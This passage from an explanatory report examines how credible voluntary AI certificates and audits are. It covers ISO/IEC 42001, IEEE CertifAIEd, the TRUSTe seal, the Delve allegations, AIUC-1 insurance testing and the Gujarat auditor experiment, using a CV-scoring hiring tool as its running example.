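The impact ratio is now 28 divided by 45, or 0.62, and a qualified woman is less likely to get an interview than a qualified man. The tool fails both fairness measures in the original example.

The vendor can still hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppose its risk criteria allow a gap of up to 15 percentage points between qualified men and qualified women. The vendor tests the new version, finds a gap of 10 points and records the risk as acceptable. It describes the effect on women in its impact assessment, and the designated manager approves the remaining risk. The outside auditor finds a written criterion, a test, a comparison and a signature, in the right order.

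A good auditor would ask why the vendor chose 15 points. The vendor's policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, including discrimination law. An auditor could object if the vendor had never considered whether the gap might be illegal. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap.

The vendor could also keep the tool out of the certificate's scope and certify only its internal use of AI. If the tool is in scope, the auditors might still sample a different product. The vendor would risk failing the audit if it had never assessed the tool's effects on applicants, or if it had found a gap above its own limit and done nothing.

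An IEEE assessment would be more likely to reveal the problem, because the evidence has to be about this tool. The profile should put the tool in the high-impact level, since a bad score can deprive someone of a job, and IEEE gives loss of access to employment as an example of the harm biased systems can do. All the bias requirements would then apply. The vendor would have to submit its test results and justify the 15-point limit, and the certifier could reject the justification.

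The rule about new settings could help even more. If each new employer counts as a new setting, the vendor would need test results from each employer's own applicants, which would reveal gaps that New York's pooled figures can hide. This would be expensive for a vendor with hundreds of customers.

But IEEE has no fixed limit on bias, so a certifier who found the vendor's reasons convincing could still certify a tool with an impact ratio of 0.62. And if only the accountability criteria had applied under the profile, as in Vienna, the vendor might never have had to submit the figures for women and men.

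### Faults that a single test misses

The best argument for certifying the organisation is that AI systems change. If the CV-scoring tool passes every test in January and the vendor retrains it in March, the January results are for a version no longer in use. The applicants can also change while the software stays the same.

A working management system should catch this. The vendor would assess the risks of the retrained model before releasing it, monitor who gets interviews, and trace any new gap to its cause. The certifier would ask to see records of this work at the next surveillance audit. The same procedures would apply to the vendor's future products, an advantage that Mökander and Floridi also saw in AstraZeneca's governance audit.

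The pymetrics case supports this argument, because no test before release could have measured the gaps that researchers later found among real applicants. Measuring such gaps requires continued monitoring, with someone responsible for acting on the results.

However, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether such monitoring took place and what the company did about the results, but would not normally repeat the calculations. A management system is also unlikely to reveal a fault that the company has decided not to measure. If the CV-scoring vendor never collects applicants' ages, it can carry out thorough internal audits on schedule for years without discovering that the tool rejects most people over 55.

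IEEE's criteria deal with change to some extent, since the bias requirements include a monitoring process and a plan for intervening when bias becomes unacceptable. But the four steps IEEE describes end with the award of the mark and include no yearly visit to check whether the organisation has followed its plan.

An IEEE certificate that covers the bias criteria is more informative for an employer about to buy the tool, provided the vendor has not changed the tool since it was certified. ISO/IEC 42001 matters more to an employer that expects to use the tool for years and wants the vendor to notice when something goes wrong. Either employer should also ask for the test results, because neither certificate contains them.

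### How many companies have certificates, and what they cost

Nobody publishes an official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises the annual count of management-system certificates, lists 96,709 for information security but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates that about 350 organisations had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by mid-2026. NovelVista is a weak source, but its figure is consistent with BSI (2026), which said in April that only a small number of organisations had one.

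Interest seems to be much wider. In November 2025, BSI reported that 26% of respondents said their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Aligning requires no outside audit, and BSI has a commercial interest in demand for certification. The standard also became a European standard in 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2026), but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

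IEEE keeps an online registry of the products it has certified. Five years after the pilot, IEEE still presents Vienna as a notable example on its European website. According to the same page, the cost and duration of product certification depend on size and scope.

In 2026 IEEE added a cheaper option, under which a licensed assessor carries out a basic review and the company can list its product as "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE explains that such an assessment does not meet the requirements for full certification, but a job applicant could easily confuse the two labels. These are the published prices:

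| Item | Who pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment licence | The assessor | $999 a year |
| Registry listing for an assessed product | The company | $499 a year |
| Upgrade from an assessed product to full certification | The company | $2,999 once, less the listing fee |

IEEE does not list what assessors charge, and the company's staff time may cost more than any of these fees. Vienna's 150-page submission covered only part of one set of criteria, for a low-risk system. An organisation with a high-risk hiring tool would have much more to document.

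ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no reliable public price because the length of the audit varies by client. The Australian edition of the standard, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), sells for about 242 Australian dollars, so a rejected applicant would have to pay to learn what the vendor's certificate meant.

There seems to be no published evidence that either certificate has made an AI system fairer or safer. AWS reports a surveillance audit without findings, which means that the auditors found no departure from the standard but doesn't show how the four services affected people. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a certified start-up, but a single company cannot show what certificates achieve in general. A better test would compare how outcomes for applicants changed after vendors became certified with how they changed at similar vendors without certificates. Researchers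 have had little time to do this, because the oldest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are less than three years old and the first recertifications are still approaching.

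## The TRUSTe privacy seal and what makes a voluntary certificate credible

The TRUSTe privacy seal was an older voluntary certificate that eBay and many other websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the trustworthiness of websites with and without the seal. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI certificates.

TRUSTe began in California in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. Websites that met its privacy requirements could pay up to $7,999 a year to display its seal. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy and safety.

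### How a seal can inform buyers or mislead them

A vendor of hiring software knows far more about its product than an employer does, which economists call an information asymmetry. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of hidden quality in AI systems. Credence attributes, such as bias, show up only as a pattern over many cases, so a single rejected applicant cannot see them, but a certifier that collects enough data can. Outsiders cannot observe Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly a vendor tested its tool before release, without inside information.

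A certificate can signal to buyers a quality they can't see, but only if it is harder or more expensive for careless firms to get than for careful ones.

Suppose 100 vendors sell CV-scoring tools, and 80 of them are careful. Sixty of the careful vendors have loyal customers and would each earn only $3,000 more a year with a seal. The other 20 careful vendors and the 20 careless ones would each earn $20,000 more. The seal costs $5,000 a year, and any vendor can get it by filling in a form. The 60 vendors with loyal customers don't buy it, but the other 40 do. An employer who picks a vendor at random has an 80% chance of getting a careful one, but an employer who insists on the seal has only a 50% chance. This is called adverse selection, which here means that the firms that most want the seal are disproportionately the ones that least deserve it.

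If the certifier tests each tool, and careless vendors would each have to spend $40,000 on repairs to pass, the seal is no longer worth the money to them.

| Type of seal | Vendors that buy it | Careful vendors among those with the seal |
|---|---|---|
| A form, if every vendor would earn $20,000 more | 80 careful, 20 careless | 80% |
| A form, if established vendors would earn only $3,000 more | 20 careful, 20 careless | 50% |
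| A real test, if established vendors would earn only $3,000 more | 20 careful | 100% |

If the repairs cost only $10,000, the careless vendors would pay for them, and the seal would have improved 20 products.

Edelman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Let p be the share of all sites that are trustworthy, c the share of trustworthy sites that have the seal, and u the share of untrustworthy sites that have it. Then:

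chance that a site with the seal is trustworthy = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + u × (1 − p))

This is higher than p only if c is greater than u. In the middle row of the table, c is 0.25 and u is 1, so the seal ought to make an employer more suspicious.

### Edelman's comparison of websites

Edelman tested the TRUSTe seal using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites' trustworthiness with automated systems. The systems entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Finally, they checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

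Edelman matched these ratings with TRUSTe's member list for about half a million of the most visited websites:

| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Most certified sites were trustworthy, but certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts. After a tester gave it an email address, that address received 485 messages a week from many different senders.

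Edelman tested whether certified sites looked worse only because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail an automated test. When he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. The difference also remained after he controlled for a site's popularity and whether it was a .com or a .org.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It added that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer members, and that a database error had put another on its customer list. The point about privacy is fair, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, as Edelman acknowledges. The comparison therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but not that TRUSTe misapplied its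 rules. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

In 2004, TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet after users complained, and cleared it. A later lawsuit by New York's Attorney General revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

### Why untrustworthy sites could get the seal

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers who earn a fee for each certificate, and nothing for a rejection, are unlikely to write tough rules.

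Edelman suggests that websites kept paying for such a seal because some visitors were slow to learn to ignore it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies gave the seal. The membership lists fit this explanation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had only recent ratings and applied them to the older lists, so the figures suggest that TRUSTe admitted less trustworthy sites over time, not that its early members deteriorated.

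A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the study, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This number is too small for a firm conclusion, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, reported issuing only 631 certificates, and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. Strict checks may have made its seal more reliable, but they also made it slow to get, and few websites chose to take part.

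### The yearly reviews that TRUSTe missed

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over allegations that this was untrue. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that some members' privacy policies still described TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation years after it had become a for-profit company.

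TRUSTe said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed websites had broken TRUSTe's privacy rules, but nobody could have known whether they had. Visitors could click on the seal to see a page on TRUSTe's website with the member's name and the dates for which the seal was valid, which gave false reassurance if TRUSTe had skipped that member's review.

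Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe paid $200,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, which runs until at least 2035, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how or how often it reviews companies. For ten years, TRUSTe also had to give the FTC sworn details of how it assessed members of its children's privacy programme.

The payment was less than $200 for each missed review. Consumer groups called it too low to deter future violations and wanted the FTC to publish TRUSTe's reports on children's privacy, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC refused to raise the payment or publish the reports, and said the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it failed to conduct. By that account, the settlement took back much of the money but added no fine. The case shows that a regulator can act against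 a misleading certifier under ordinary consumer-protection law, without a law on certification.

### The conditions for useful AI certification

Cihon and colleagues argue that certification can reduce information asymmetries about AI and give companies a reason to improve, because they get credit for meeting a standard and risk being exposed if they don't. They say it can fail through symbol-substance decoupling, where a company has the certificate but doesn't meet the criteria, or means-ends decoupling, where the company meets the criteria but the certificate still doesn't achieve its purpose. TRUSTe had both problems. It could not know whether unreviewed members still met its rules, and members that did meet them could still flood visitors with junk mail.

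To keep certificates accurate, Cihon and colleagues want continuous assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Failing must damage an applicant's reputation or lose it business. The criteria should suit the particular use of AI, and an expert body should update them as the technology changes. The certifier should also encourage applicants to adopt the values behind the rules, since a rigid checklist cannot cover every problem.

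They add that assessments should not be too burdensome, or good companies will stay away. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for independent evidence, which takes time and money to collect. Malta launched a demanding voluntary scheme in 2020 that required most systems to include software for containing specified failures and logging activity. Nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote about it the following year.

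Their optimism comes largely from studies of older certificates. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with these practices performed better. These are correlations, so well-run companies may have been more likely to seek certification. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness. In 2021, Cihon and colleagues considered the methods for testing fairness immature.

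They also reviewed an early version of IEEE's scheme and recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias. Separate marks would have made Vienna's certificate, which covered only accountability, easier to interpret.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute in 2026 raised similar questions about security and privacy certificates. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain them. One of its main products helps with SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. In March an anonymous former client published a long list of accusations in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The client alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review and that audit firms approved them without proper checks. The client also alleges that the software supplied minutes of board meetings that never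 happened, and that companies could publish a page of impressive security measures before they had done any work.

Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report, that reports resemble each other because companies use the same standard controls, and that its pre-filled documents are templates for customers to correct. Delve's founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarises a TechCrunch report in which Delve's chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits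 and dropped some audit firms from its network.

The allegations come from an anonymous, unhappy customer and are unproven, as the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights stresses. But Delve confirms that it supplies pre-filled board minutes, and it says that customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. Even if every auditor did honest work, a customer's business partner would find it hard to tell how much of the final report was the auditor's own judgement.

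### Features of a credible certificate

Each of these failures suggests a safeguard. The table applies them to the CV-scoring tool:

| Feature | Problem it addresses | What the CV-scoring tool would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | Visitors seem to have taken a privacy seal as proof of general good conduct | A fairness measure and pass mark that anyone can read for free |
| Stated scope and version | IEEE publicised Vienna's mark without mentioning the email classifier it covered | The version number, the type of job and the cut-off score |
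| Accredited, independent assessors | TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments | Tests run by an assessor whose competence an accreditation body has checked |
| Published findings | HireVue left its auditor's main caveat out of a press release | Results for each group, and any faults the vendor has not repaired |
| Searchable register | Anyone can copy a logo | An entry on the certifier's website |
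| Expiry | Seals stayed valid although TRUSTe had skipped the yearly review | An end date that moves only after a new review |
| Reassessment after changes | A retrained model may behave differently from the one tested | New tests whenever the vendor retrains the model |
| Complaints | TRUSTe required no changes after 3,416 complaints | A way for rejected applicants to reach the certifier, and published outcomes |
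| Withdrawal | TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years | Public removal from the register, with the reason |

A register also helps against forgery. *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that AiNet's former chief executive paid $1.8 million in August 2026 to resolve a false-claims case linked to an allegedly falsified data-centre certification. But a register is reliable only if proper reviews support its entries. TRUSTe had an online page with validity dates for each seal, and the dates were misleading because nothing forced TRUSTe to do a review before renewing them.

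The threat of withdrawal deters careless vendors only if withdrawal is likely enough. In the earlier example, a careless vendor made $15,000 a year from the form-filling seal after paying the fee. If losing the seal in public would cost it $150,000 in sales, a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal each year would cancel the profit. TRUSTe had more than 1,000 members from 2000 onwards and withdrew two seals in a decade, so a careless member ran almost no risk of losing its seal.

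Reassessment is the hardest feature to get right for AI. A vendor that retrains its model every week cannot pay for a full assessment each time, but one that retrains once a year should have to. The certificate could specify which changes require new tests, such as new training data, a different kind of job or a fall of more than 0.05 in the impact ratio. The vendor would then have to monitor that ratio continuously.

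Even with these features, companies still pay the certifiers that assess them. Accreditation reduces the temptation to please a paying client, provided the accreditation body is willing to suspend careless certifiers. Edelman also suggests making certifiers legally liable for negligent mistakes, or having regulators collect and publish complaints about certified companies. Liability would give certifiers a reason to refuse weak applicants, but it would also raise their fees.

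### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Certifiers and their clients have good reasons for keeping parts of an assessment private. A full account of how the CV-scoring tool works would help competitors copy it and applicants game it. Describing a security fault before the vendor has fixed it would help attackers. Results for very small groups can reveal personal information. If only three applicants belong to an ethnic group and the published selection rate is zero, anyone who knows them will know that the tool rejected them.

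Most of these problems have partial solutions. The certifier can leave out results for groups below a minimum number of people. A minimum number works better here than New York City's 2% threshold, which can exclude thousands of people. The certifier can also delay publishing a fault to allow time for repairs, as the pymetrics auditors agreed to do for 30 days. Source code and full test records can go to the assessor and the accreditation body under a duty of confidentiality.

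Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding the results themselves. A competitor cannot rebuild a model from its error rates for women and men, and employers in New York City already have to publish impact ratios. The public part of a certificate could therefore include the criteria, the tests, the results for each large group and any remaining faults, without exposing how the model works.

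Confidential reports are also difficult to compare. DeepDelver accuses Delve of producing identical reports for all its clients. Delve attributes the similarities to standard templates. DeepDelver says some clients began to investigate together only after learning by email that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their reports. If the reports had been public from the start, customers and rival auditors could have compared them sooner and asked for an explanation.

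## Who buys and sells AI audits in the United States

An American company that wants an outside check of its AI can go to a specialist firm, an accountant, a certification body, a non-profit or an insurance start-up. They use similar words for quite different products:

| Seller | What it sells | Criteria | Typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABL AI | Audits, certification, advice and courses | New York City's rules, for bias audits | Vendors of hiring software, such as Harver |
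| ORCAA | Audits designed around one use of a system | Concerns raised by people the system affects | Vendors such as HireVue |
| Accounting firms such as EY | Reports on a company's controls | Accountants' own criteria, sometimes with an AI framework | Companies whose customers want reassurance |
| BSI | Certificates | ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 | Companies that develop or use AI |
| ForHumanity | Audit services and training for auditors | Its own certification schemes | Organisations that want an audit, and people who want to qualify as auditors |
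| AIUC | Tests, certificates and insurance | AIUC-1 | Companies that sell or use AI agents |

### Specialists and non-profits

BABL AI has audited and certified AI systems since 2018. It also advises companies on responsible AI and teaches online courses, according to Werner (2025) in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. A firm that sells both advice and audits can still be independent, as long as it never audits a system it helped to design. A buyer who relies on an audit should ask whether the auditor helped to design the system.

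The charity ForHumanity worked with the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology to create a certification that trains auditors to find risks to people with disabilities, according to *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) from the NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. New York City's bias audits leave out disability, so an auditor with this training could tell an employer what the city's audit would miss, such as whether a CV-scoring tool marks down people who took time off for medical treatment.

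### Accountants and certification bodies

Accountants already sell System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which AI companies know well. There are three types, all on companies that provide services to others. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports, the type in the Delve dispute, cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 3 reports cover the same subjects for general readers. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* presents SOC reports as a model for AI audits. The journal belongs to the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which would like its members to do those audits.

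EY is updating its SOC reports for AI and offers other services that cover a system from development to retirement. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects accountants to examine how a system functions when they work for its developer, and to focus on governance when they work for a company that uses it.

An employer could learn from a SOC 2 report whether the CV-scoring vendor protects applicants' data. But SOC 2's five subjects do not include fairness, so an accountant needs other criteria to report on bias. Journal of Accountancy suggests ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Richard Jackson of EY says auditors usually have to add to such frameworks, because a system that books holidays needs less precision than one used in heart surgery.

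The sellers also overlap. BSI, which is better known for certifying management systems, sells the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a certificate for a start-up's standard.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, often by operating other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its founders believe that insurance can push companies towards safer AI. Kvist, a co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that a company whose agent passes the audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

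Schellman, an American assessment firm that works on these audits, says AIUC first helps the client close gaps in its policies, operations and software. AIUC then runs simulated attacks on the agent to check for invented answers, leaked data, harmful output, unsafe use of other software, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An independent assessor such as Schellman then gathers and evaluates evidence of whether the client meets the standard. AIUC issues the certificate and, according to Schellman, tests the agent again every quarter.

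ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers what its agents do when customers use them, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Its quarterly tests are an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors need not test any product. But business risk is mainly risk to the company. An agent could keep its data secure and never invent an answer, yet reject women more often than equally qualified men. BSI lists "societal risks" among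 the areas AIUC certification covers, so an employer buying an agent to interview applicants should ask whether any of the tests compared groups of applicants.

AIUC also has several roles that could conflict. It wrote the standard, helps clients meet it, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman does no consulting under the scheme, which keeps at least the evidence-gathering separate. AIUC's founders argue that a lax certificate would cost AIUC money, because it would bear losses on the agents it had certified. TRUSTe had no such reason to be strict. The founders' argument is strongest for harms that lead to large claims, such as leaked customer data, provided AIUC keeps a substantial part of the risk. It is much weaker for discrimination, because rejected applicants who do not know that an agent treated them unfairly will not file claims.

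### Why companies buy audits

Regulation was already the main reason given for audits in Schiff's 2022 interviews. Since 2023, New York City's law has created demand for yearly bias audits, and in 2026 Illinois went further by requiring audits of AI developers.

Customers can create demand for audits even when no law requires them. An employer choosing between two CV-scoring tools might ask both vendors for an audit report, then require a yearly audit in its contract with the one it picks. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO* that such a buyer should check who the assessor is, what skills they have, and what the assessment covered and excluded.

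Insurance is a newer reason, and there seems to be no public figure for how much an AIUC-1 certificate lowers a premium.

The threat of a lawsuit might lead a vendor to commission an audit to show that it took care, or to avoid one so that no document records a problem. Several people interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* had met companies that preferred not to know about problems. One head of internal audit said that companies fear "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it".

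According to Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA, reputation was the main pressure on companies in 2022, but it worked only "sometimes". In the same study's survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure.

What clients want from an audit depends on why they buy it. An employer that needs one only to meet New York City's requirements has little reason to pay for more than the required calculations. A vendor trying to win a cautious customer will buy whatever audit that customer accepts, and a company worried about bad publicity may care most about getting a statement it can quote.

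### The size of the market

There is no reliable public figure for how much American companies spend on AI audits. Commercial forecasts cannot supply one because they define the market differently. Some count audits by outside firms, while others add software, consulting or companies' own staff.

Suppose an employer spends $20,000 on an outside audit of the CV-scoring tool, $50,000 on software that monitors the tool, and $130,000 on a manager for AI governance. A forecast of the audit market would include $20,000 of this spending, a forecast for AI governance products and services $70,000, and a forecast for all spending on responsible AI $200,000. Forecasts can therefore differ tenfold and all be correct. A forecast may also cover the whole world, or include audits in which accountants use AI to check ordinary accounts.

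The sellers are also hard to count. Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, but the list includes campaigners, researchers and regulators as well as firms that sell audits.

### What auditors had to work with in 2022 and 2023

The auditors in that survey had little power over their clients. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% could not get clients to commit to fixing problems by a set date. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the client never made. They named cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their biggest obstacles. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools.

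The auditors also published very little. Although 82% of respondents supported making audit results at least partly public, only four of 43 auditors provided a link to any results when the researchers asked. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing results. Publishing did not seem to hurt an auditor's reputation, since everyone whom more than one respondent named among the best had published at least one audit.

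Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at the tools available to auditors. They collected 390 tools up to September 2023, including software, checklists and guides, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which people use them, with some tools counted more than once:

| Stage of the audit | Tools |
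|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 194 |
| Analysing a system's performance | 126 |
| Discovering harms | 45 |
| Collecting data | 43 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 14 |
| Getting access to a company's models or data | 13 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

An auditor of the CV-scoring tool could therefore choose from many checklists and programs for measuring error rates, but would find few tools for getting data from a reluctant vendor or explaining the results to applicants. Ojewale and colleagues found that practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. The number of tools is only a rough guide to what auditors lack, because one good tool for getting company data could be more useful than 50 checklists.

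Buyers now have more options, including certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, neither of which existed in 2022. The accountants' professional body has since entered the market, and CDT describes a growing number of proposals for third-party assessment from lawmakers, the federal government and industry. But many of the new commitments do not specify who should carry out the assessments. In September 2026 large AI companies agreed with the White House to bring in outside assessors. Desai points out that the agreement does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. The objection is sound, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

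### Who is qualified to audit AI

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a July 2026 column in the Chicago Tribune, complained that the state's new law relied on a profession that does not exist. Accountants think much of that profession does exist. The AICPA told the NTIA that AI auditors should have professional licences, ethical standards and independent quality control, such as reviews by other firms. ForHumanity wanted auditors to be legally liable for "false assurance of compliance". In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) call for compulsory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight.

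Many people in the field were much less keen on formal accreditation. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to rank 13 possible regulations, 75 of the 152 put accreditation of auditors last. Critics fear it could become a formality, or exclude journalists, academics and community groups, who have found some of the best-known faults in AI systems. The NTIA adds that strict requirements could leave too few auditors and raise prices, although weak ones could make audits less effective.

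Requiring a credential only for audits that a law demands could settle much of this dispute. ProPublica needed no licence to analyse the risk scores used in American courts, and a rule for paid auditors need not change that.

Accountants' professional rules about how to work transfer quite well to AI. An auditor should plan the job, keep records, question convenient answers and have another professional review the result, whether the subject is a balance sheet or a hiring model. American accountants must also have enough expertise on the team in the subject they examine. For the CV-scoring tool, the team would need people who understand machine learning and statistics. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

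The rules give less guidance on what to measure. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established accounting standards, but AI has no equally complete set. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes accounting software, told Journal of Accountancy that vendors first consider their own risks, which helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". If the CV-scoring vendor considers data theft its greatest risk, a professional audit could cover passwords in detail without examining women's scores.

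Independence is another difficulty. In an example from Farley and Lansang, an auditor finds that an insurer's pricing model uses outdated data, then plans the repair and introduces new controls. Later audits check compliance. If the same auditor does those audits, it will be judging its own work, a conflict that accountants' independence rules try to prevent. Some people who responded to the NTIA wanted to borrow the definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on company accounts. That law restricts the other services an auditor can sell to a client and puts auditors under an oversight body, but it still lets companies choose and pay their auditors.

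### When the auditee chooses and pays

O'Neil told the researchers in 2022 that she could not demand that clients publish their audits: "[Clients] simply won't hire me." She was one of the best-known auditors in the field, so less established firms probably had even less bargaining power.

Even an honest auditor can feel this pressure. Suppose an auditor charges the CV-scoring vendor $20,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for five more years. An unfavourable report could cost the auditor $100,000 in future fees. Suppose also that a falsely favourable report would cost the auditor $1 million if discovered, but the chance of discovery is only 2%. The expected cost of leniency is then $20,000, far less than the fees at stake. If someone rechecked enough audits to raise that chance to 20%, the expected cost would be $200,000, and the auditor would be better off financially reporting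 honestly.

Some people who wrote to the NTIA warned that clients can "capture" auditors who meet every formal test of independence. The research institute Data & Society recommended finding another way to fund audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment matters comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Factories with high pollution potential had to get a yearly audit, and they chose and paid their own auditors.

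Each team of auditors needed members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories typically paid less for an audit than the auditor would have spent taking and analysing all the required samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

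The experiment covered 473 factories. In about half of them, the researchers changed how the audits worked:

| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | From the factory, about $480 on average | From a central fund, about $900 on average |
| Checks on accuracy | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated 20% of readings without warning the factory |
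| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from about $700 to $1,050 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

To compare the two groups, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some factories with the usual audits. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

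Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the reformed group.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties help explain this. It often threatened to close factories that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but rarely did so for small violations.

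Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts support each other. Auditors could pocket higher fees if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if factories could choose their auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually learn to collude with the people who check them.

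Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and rechecks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the revised scheme, dated January 2015, also includes a predetermined fee.

### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

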